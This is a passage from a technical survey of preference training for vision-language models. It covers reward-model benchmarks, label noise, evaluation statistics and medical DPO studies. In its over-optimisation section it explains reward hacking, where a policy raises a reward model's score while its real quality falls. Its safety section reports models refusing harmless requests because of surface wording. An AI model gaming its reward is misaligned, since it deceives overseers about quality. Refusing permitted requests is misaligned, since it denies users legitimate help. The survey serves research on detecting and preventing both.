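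Some published scores are unreliable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that the original evaluation of R1-Reward always presented the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first position would have scored very well. They measured R1-Reward at 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with the published 82.2%. Their figure may be too low, because the model often got stuck repeating itself and they couldn't extract a verdict. They also question the 82.2% that another model, BaseReward, reports on VL-RewardBench. Its category scores, weighted by the number of pairs, would give about 86%.

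A reward model can also do well on a benchmark because it has trained on similar pairs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained one on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, and it scored 94.7% on the same project's benchmark but only 51.2% on VL-RewardBench.

It is less clear whether a high benchmark score makes a reward model more useful. Li, Wei and colleagues had judges pick the best of several sampled answers to exam questions, and found that the accuracy of the chosen answers had a correlation above 0.9 with the judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench. Li, Fan and colleagues found no such link for their linear layers. Two layers trained on different parts of the same data scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the relevant parts of Multimodal RewardBench, but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucination.

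They then trained a layer on the policy's own answers, which software had marked as right or wrong. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two earlier versions. But when it picked one of 16 captions, the share of picked captions containing a hallucinated object was 5.1 percentage points lower than in the policy's ordinary output. The earlier versions brought no improvement. The software labelled the captions using CHAIR, which was also used to measure the result, so the gain covers only the objects that CHAIR can detect.

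### Reward models that hardly use the image

A reward model can learn an unconditional preference, just as a policy can. Li, Wen and colleagues trained reward models from InternVL2-8B on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, then repeated the training and testing without images. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

| Images in training and testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
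|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Adding the image raised accuracy by less than two points on every dataset. Balancing answer lengths lowered the text-only models' accuracy only slightly, so length wasn't the main clue. In POVID, for example, the rejected answers often contained added descriptive details irrelevant to the question, and the reward model could learn to penalise such details without checking them against the image.

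These clues don't carry over from one dataset to another. The reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own datasets and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID was right every time on its own data but fell to 47.8% in one test, slightly worse than guessing.

Li, Wen and colleagues divided the unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only model ranked them correctly. On average, the ordinary reward models' accuracy was 39.5 points lower on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Reliance on text would produce this gap, but so would mislabelled or unusually difficult pairs, which both kinds of model would tend to miss.

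One remedy is to train a text-only reward model alongside the ordinary one and give more weight to preference pairs on which the text is misleading. In one study, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5% with this method. The weighting could also give more influence to wrong labels, so developers should inspect the pairs with the highest weights.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

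Researchers call reward hacking over-optimisation when it follows a period of real improvement. Suppose a reward model adds one point for every sentence in a description. The first sentence adds 4 points of real quality, and each later sentence adds one point less than the one before it. The sixth therefore subtracts 1, because the model writing the description has run out of things it can see clearly. Going from two sentences to four doubles the reward and raises real quality from 7 to 10. Going from five to ten also doubles the reward, but real quality falls from 10 to −5.

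Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect for text models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller ones learned from its labels. When a policy trained against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

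quality gained = d · (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β is not the one in DPO. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and returns to its starting level at about 55. Larger reward models and more preference data allowed greater gains.

Developers can limit the damage by penalising drift, stopping training early, collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, or using verifiable rewards where a program can check the answers.

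The design of the reward model also affects whether training works. Yang, Ma and colleagues found that GRPO was unstable and often failed to converge with a reward model that scored each answer separately. With their joint model, the reward on held-out prompts rose steadily. Reward can also rise during over-optimisation, so the improvement they report in open-ended answers is more useful evidence.

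### Wrong labels in public datasets

A developer who uses existing preference pairs also inherits their labelling errors. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five public datasets of text preferences by scoring both answers in every pair with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the scores agreed with the label only 70% to 80% of the time. Agreement was higher on the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to identify.

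The reward model can also be wrong, so the 20% to 30% of labels it disagrees with are not necessarily all mistakes. If the labels were right 90% of the time and the reward model 85%, with independent errors, they would disagree on 22% of pairs, though only 10% of the labels would be wrong. Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, but reward models can share biases, and only people could establish how many labels are wrong.

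Filtering still appears to help. A mixture of the best parts of the five datasets was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the strongest single dataset, and models trained on the mixture did better on key benchmarks. Selecting by prompt quality or by reward alone was not enough.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect with multimodal data. Adding five public datasets to their own pairs lowered their reward model's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench from 79.3% to 74.2%. They then used reward models and other judges to correct or discard doubtful labels. Accuracy returned to 79.3%, and accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 79.1% to 83.5%, so the datasets contained useful information as well as noise.

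### What preference training leaves unchanged

A model can learn from a preference pair only what differs between its two answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects the opinions that text models express. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then asked them 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and found 92% agreement.

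SFT changed these positions early in training, in a direction that depended on the demonstrations. Two datasets that weren't meant to teach political opinions had different effects on Llama-3-3B's answers about immigration. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly affected neutral answers but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

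Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, using two common preference datasets. Most of the resulting changes in the models' positions were small, and they were usually smaller than those from SFT. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which is not quite accurate, because SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than SFT on Alpaca had raised support on immigration.

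This is mostly because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually took the same position and differed in length, tone or style. When the team built 9,453 pairs, each with one supportive and one opposing answer, DPO had a much larger effect. On immigration, with the supportive answers marked as chosen, DPO shifted measured support by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15 and PPO by zero. PPO changed the model more when the team weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

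A developer who wants to change a model's position on a topic therefore needs preference pairs whose responses take different positions on it, or better demonstrations. The paper says that a smaller β in DPO keeps the model closer to the SFT model, but DPO's derivation implies the opposite. The experiments used only text, so they don't show how an image affects the positions a model takes.

### Safety training

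Several of these limits affect safety training at once. It has to teach a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar, and whether a request is harmful may depend on the image.

Demonstrations are the simplest approach. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), Zong, Bohdal and colleagues found that visual fine-tuning can weaken the refusals a language model has already learned, and then introduced VLGuard, a dataset with about 2,000 training images. Harmless images come with both an acceptable request, which the model should answer, and an unsafe one, which it should refuse, so the model can't use the image alone to decide whether to refuse.

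Preference data can rank different ways of declining or helping with a request. *SPA-VL* (2024) describes about 100,000 questions with images, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, for training with DPO or PPO. But a single label has to cover both safety and helpfulness, just as a label comparing two pictures covers both fidelity and beauty.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) separates the two judgements. Annotators compare answers for helpfulness and for safety, and the developers train a reward model on the first set of labels and a cost model on the second. The policy then maximises

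reward − λ · cost

where λ rises when the average cost exceeds a set limit and falls when it doesn't. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a safe answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5, the harmful answer scores 2 and the safe one 1.5. With λ at 1, the harmful answer scores 1 and the safe one 2. This makes the trade-off explicit, although the cost model can have the same blind spots as any other reward model.

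SFT may still matter more than preference training for safety. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, "SFT drives Gemini's safety properties", as evidence that their own findings about values extend to safety. Preference training can also backfire. For example, DPO on near-identical refusals made text models refuse less often.

*Safety Mirage* (2025) reports that vision-language models fine-tuned for safety can associate refusal with surface features of the wording instead of with harmful content. If almost every training request with a certain phrasing ends in a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing that phrasing without assessing the request. It may then refuse a harmless question about a kitchen knife in a photograph, while its low rate of unsafe answers on familiar test questions makes it look safer than it is.

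The paper proposes unlearning, which aims to remove harmful knowledge from the model instead of teaching it when to refuse. Developers who keep using demonstrations can weaken the shortcut by writing safe and unsafe requests in the same style and about the same kinds of image, so that only the content determines the right response. They should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test of only unsafe requests.

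## Checking whether the preference stage helped

A model that scores higher after the preference stage may have learned from the comparisons. But the gain could also come from extra training on good answers, better guessing from the text, a benchmark that favours short answers, or chance. Separating these explanations takes two extra training runs and a question-by-question comparison of the results.

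### The comparisons a fair test needs

| Compare the preference-trained model with | What a clear advantage rules out |
|---|---|
| The SFT model from just before the stage | The gain came from earlier changes, such as better demonstrations |
| The same SFT model after more SFT on the chosen answers alone | The gain came from further training on good answers |
| A copy that went through the same preference training without images | The gain came from the wording of the answers |

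A fourth check is to run text-only tests before and after the preference stage, to make sure that the model didn't lose other language abilities as its answers about images improved.

Training on the chosen answers alone is the control that most often changes the conclusions. In the MPO experiments, it achieved most of the gain on MathVista. This control needs its own learning-rate search. For claims about vision, a control trained without images matters just as much, as the mDPO experiments showed.

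For the text-only tests, the developer should look at individual scores as well as the average. With MPO, InternVL2-8B's average rose but its MMLU score fell. The model may also have been harmed even if a drop isn't statistically significant. If the measured loss is 1 point with a standard error of 2, the true loss could easily be 4 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter approach, which is to set the largest acceptable change in advance and then test whether the data rule out anything bigger.

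The same paper uses a null test that a developer can easily repeat. The SFT model answers the whole benchmark twice with different random seeds, and the developer compares the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. If such comparisons often show a "significant" difference, the error bars are too small.

### Chance on a test with 96 questions

When the mDPO researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO, its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 57% to 65%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from all the questions it could have contained. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

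SE = √(0.57 × 0.43/96 + 0.65 × 0.35/96) ≈ 0.07

The difference of 0.08 is only 1.1 standard errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.22, so DPO may have made the model much worse, made it slightly better or left it unchanged. If the two rates stayed the same, the test would need about 300 questions for the difference to reach two standard errors.

The two sets of answers aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions and one was trained from the other. Many of the same questions were probably hard for both. A paired analysis cancels this shared difficulty by taking the difference on each question, so only the questions on which exactly one model hallucinated contribute to the overall difference.

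The published rates correspond to 55 and 62 answers with a hallucination, a difference of 7. The table gives three hypothetical ways that difference could arise.

| Only the SFT model hallucinated | Only the DPO model hallucinated | Paired standard error | Difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 questions | 26 questions | 0.070 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.040 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.031 | 2.4 |

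The published rates are the same in all three rows, but only the last row is good evidence that DPO did harm. A reader can't tell from the averages alone which row applies, so papers should report the paired standard error or release the result for every question.

Sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores reduces the noise further. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions also adds noise. For a test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points with pairing alone and 1 to 2 points with pairing and averaging.

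Several questions about one image give less information about a model's accuracy than the same number about different images. A model that misreads one of POPE's images, for example, may get several of the six questions about it wrong. The developer should therefore calculate the standard error by treating each image, rather than each question, as an independent sample. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that this kind of correction tripled the standard error.

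None of these calculations covers variation between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure.

### How benchmarks mislead

Because most hallucination tests ignore omissions, a model can improve its score by mentioning less. Suppose each object in a description has a 5% chance of being wrong. Then 40% of descriptions with ten objects contain at least one error, compared with only 23% of those with five, although the model is no better at recognising objects.

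*Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much answer length can affect the hallucination rate. When the prompt was changed from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", the average description from one version of InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, fell from 105 words to 10. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 15.1% to 3.7% without any training. Anyone who claims that the preference stage reduced hallucination should therefore also report average answer length and coverage before and after it.

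MMHal-Bench has a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well, and recommend using LLaVA-Bench alongside it to check that the answers are still helpful.

On yes/no tests, a change in how readily the model says "yes" can look like a change in perception. Yan and colleagues rewrote POPE's questions in negated form, which reversed the correct answers. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and it answered "yes" only 2.1% of the time. Across 20 models, the correlation between scores on the original and rewritten questions was 0.36. Some of these older models may have misunderstood the negation, so the problem is probably smaller in newer ones. Reporting the share of "yes" answers is still an easy safeguard.

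Tests that use a model as a judge are less repeatable. When Yan and colleagues ran MMHal-Bench twice on the same 20 models, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88, compared with over 0.99 for POPE. Those models varied widely in quality, so two versions of one model are likely to be harder to tell apart.

The judge can also be wrong. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports disagreement with about 20% of the MMHal-Bench verdicts reviewed from its own experiments. It attributes this to the judge's lack of access to the image, and uses GPT-4o with the image instead. Yan and colleagues kept a text-only judge for their own benchmark, citing evidence that a judge given a detailed description can outperform one given the image. Either way, the developer should check a sample of verdicts by hand.

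Changing the judge can change the scores too. The GPT-4 version MMHal-Bench originally used is no longer available, so *SHIELD* (2025), which presents a method for reducing hallucination, rescored its baseline with a newer version. Copying a baseline from another paper is risky because reported scores for the same model can differ. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 2.19 on MMHal-Bench in the mDPO paper and 2.01 in the JoMPO paper, a gap about as large as the gain from ordinary DPO on Bunny.

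The most serious problem arises when the judge is the same model that labelled the preference pairs. If GPT-4o favours answers with many details, its labels teach the model being trained to add details, and it then scores those answers higher whether or not people find them better. Using a judge from another developer helps, but two judges can share a bias, so the evaluation also needs human ratings or a test with fixed answers.

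### Nine DPO variants on two medical models

In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with the SFT control on two medical models with 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. They took 10,000 instructions from each model's training data. They trained the SFT control on the reference answers, which were also the chosen answers for every DPO variant except IRPO.

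The nine variants were:

- **Text-Hallu:** GPT-4o adds errors to the reference answer to produce the rejected one.
- **Text-Noise:** the rejected answer is the model's own response to a noisy image.
- **Text-Hallu and Text-Noise with an SFT term:** these count as two further variants.
- **IRPO:** the model writes 20 answers, and those with the most and least word overlap with the reference become the chosen and rejected ones. The loss includes an SFT term.
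- **Image-Noise and Image-ROI:** the answer stays the same, and the rejected image has noise all over it or only in the medically relevant region.
- **mDPO and MMedPO:** both the answer and the image differ. MMedPO was designed for medicine and combines GPT-4o's errors with noise in the relevant region.

The tests covered three sets of questions about medical images, as well as 164 captions and 1,031 chest X-ray reports. For captions and reports, GPT-4o compared the output with individual statements from the reference text. Completeness measures how much of the reference the output conveys, and contradiction measures how much of the reference it conflicts with. The table gives percentages.

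| Training | LLaVA-Med, question accuracy | LLaVA-Med, caption contradiction | LLaVA-Med, report completeness | HuatuoGPT, question accuracy | HuatuoGPT, caption contradiction | HuatuoGPT, report completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 49.1 | 29.6 | 21.8 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 51.9 | 27.2 | 21.9 |
| Text-Hallu | 41.3 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 53.2 | 26.9 | 22.3 |
| Text-Hallu + SFT term | 42.0 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 51.7 | 28.8 | 22.4 |
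| Text-Noise | 39.0 | 11.6 | 17.7 | 51.1 | 25.9 | 22.5 |
| Text-Noise + SFT term | 40.6 | 21.2 | 13.1 | 52.4 | 25.0 | 22.1 |
| IRPO | 39.0 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 52.7 | 26.8 | 22.1 |
| Image-Noise | 40.0 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 49.6 | 24.7 | 22.8 |
| Image-ROI | 41.0 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 | 22.2 |
| mDPO | 41.9 | 20.6 | 12.8 | 50.9 | 25.2 | 21.5 |
| MMedPO | 40.1 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 51.8 | 26.9 | 22.1 |

Every variant answered more questions correctly than the original model, so without an SFT control all nine could have looked successful. But only three of the nine beat SFT on LLaVA-Med and four on HuatuoGPT-Vision, and only Text-Hallu beat it on both. The largest lead over SFT was 1.3 points. That is less than the standard error of the difference, which is about 1.4 points if the three question sets are weighted equally and the answers are independent.

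The caption results favour DPO more. Seven of the nine variants produced fewer contradictions than SFT on each model. Some of the reduction may come from captions that contain less information, since Image-Noise halved LLaVA-Med's contradictions but also lowered its caption completeness from 9.1% to 8.2%. SFT and seven of the nine variants made LLaVA-Med's reports less complete.

A physician and a medical student then graded four versions of LLaVA-Med on 40 captions and 40 reports. They found severe misreadings of the image in 33 captions from the original model, 34 after SFT, 27 after MMedPO and 20 after Text-Hallu. For reports, the counts were 33, 31, 24 and 23, in the same order. Kim and colleagues rightly emphasise that DPO mostly turned severe errors into minor ones, as only 8 of Text-Hallu's 40 captions had no error. Still, Text-Hallu severely misread 14 fewer images than SFT when writing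 the 40 captions, a difference of more than three standard errors. This is much stronger evidence for DPO than question accuracy, which barely differed between the two.

The graders also sorted the errors into four types: the wrong kind of scan, confusion of left and right or other positions, the wrong body part, and vague locations such as "right lung" instead of "right lower lobe". Kim and colleagues built 10,000 new pairs around these errors. GPT-4o changed one keyword in the answer, such as "right" to "left", and the rejected image was a real one that differed in the same way. Training LLaVA-Med on these pairs raised its question accuracy to between 45.4% and 45.6%, depending on the loss, which is over four points above SFT and well outside the sampling error.

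The paper reports no SFT run on the chosen answers from the new set. The examples in that set all contain keywords for the four error types, so the selection itself may have helped. GPT-4o also wrote the errors in several variants' rejected answers and graded the captions and reports. The search for DPO's learning rate used only Text-Hallu with an SFT term, so the other eight variants might have done better with their own settings.

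### Fine-grained preferences in medicine

*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on the few words that make a medical answer right or wrong. Its method, FIRE-MPO, makes a preference pair by editing only those words in the model's own answer, and the preference loss counts only the edited words. A second term uses an image with noise over the relevant lesion and reverses the preference. A penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps training stable.

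The table gives average scores across two sets of questions about medical images and one set of chest X-ray reports. RRPO and Mask-DPO are earlier methods that also concentrate the loss on part of the answer.

| Training | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| DPO | 64.5 | 62.7 |
| mDPO | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| MMedPO | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| Mask-DPO | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| RRPO | 68.2 | 65.3 |
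| FIRE-MPO | 69.7 | 67.4 |

Ordinary DPO again gave inconsistent results, helping one model and slightly harming the other. FIRE-MPO did best on both, but the study has no SFT control. The models were trained and tested on different parts of the same datasets, so even plain SFT could have produced a large gain. The results support choosing FIRE-MPO over the other preference methods, but they don't show how much of its 8.5-point gain on HuatuoGPT-Vision came from preferences.

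The study is more informative about how to build preference pairs. When the chosen answer was the dataset's reference and the rejected one was the model's own, DPO made the model better at ranking the pairs but not more accurate. The model had learned to imitate the length of the reference answers. On SLAKE's open-ended questions, HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 47.5% before training, 47.8% with these pairs and 55.4% with pairs made from minimally edited versions of its own answers. On VQA-RAD, where answers are short, pairs written in the style of the references worked better than edited ones.

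The evidence for the other parts of the method is weaker. Adding the lesion images raised the average by only 0.4 points. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues intend the term that uses these images to stop the model from committing to an answer when the evidence is missing, but it usually favours another definite claim that is false.

They also attribute a fall from 80.7 to 58.4 on X-ray reports to removing one direction of the drift penalty, but their own run without that direction scored 81.0. The 58.4 comes from a run with no drift penalty at all. That run's figures match Mask-DPO's exactly, so it may have lacked the lesion images as well. GPT-4o-mini both helped to build the question pairs and judged the answers. Neither medical study tested the models on text alone.

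### Symptoms and first remedies

A developer can catch some faults during training by logging the average log-probability of the chosen answers and regularly sampling new answers to a fixed set of prompts. Saving a checkpoint after every pass through the data lets the developer return to an earlier version of the model. In tests by Kim and colleagues, all nine DPO variants of LLaVA-Med lost between 3 and 8 points of question accuracy in the fourth pass, while SFT held steady. HuatuoGPT-Vision showed no consistent decline, so the right stopping point depends on the model.

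The remedies below are starting points, and each symptom can have other causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen answers' probability falls below its starting value | The two answers in many pairs are too similar, and the loss depends only on the gap between them | Add an SFT term on chosen answers that have passed a check |
| Answers grow longer without becoming more accurate | Longer answers tend to win in the pairs, or the reward model favours length | Balance the lengths in the pairs; with a reward model, add a length penalty |
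| The model repeats words or sentences | The policy has drifted too far, or the chosen answers differ in style from its own | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate |
| Training without images gives the same results | The wording reveals which answer is better | Use pairs in which the same question has opposite answers for two similar images |
| Text-only scores fall | The policy has drifted too far, or training contains too little text | Lower the learning rate, then add text-only demonstrations |
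| Hallucination falls, but so does coverage | The pairs penalise false claims but not omissions | Add pairs in which the rejected answer leaves out something important |
| The model ranks the pairs better, but test accuracy stays flat | It has learned a difference in style | Build pairs by editing the model's own answers |
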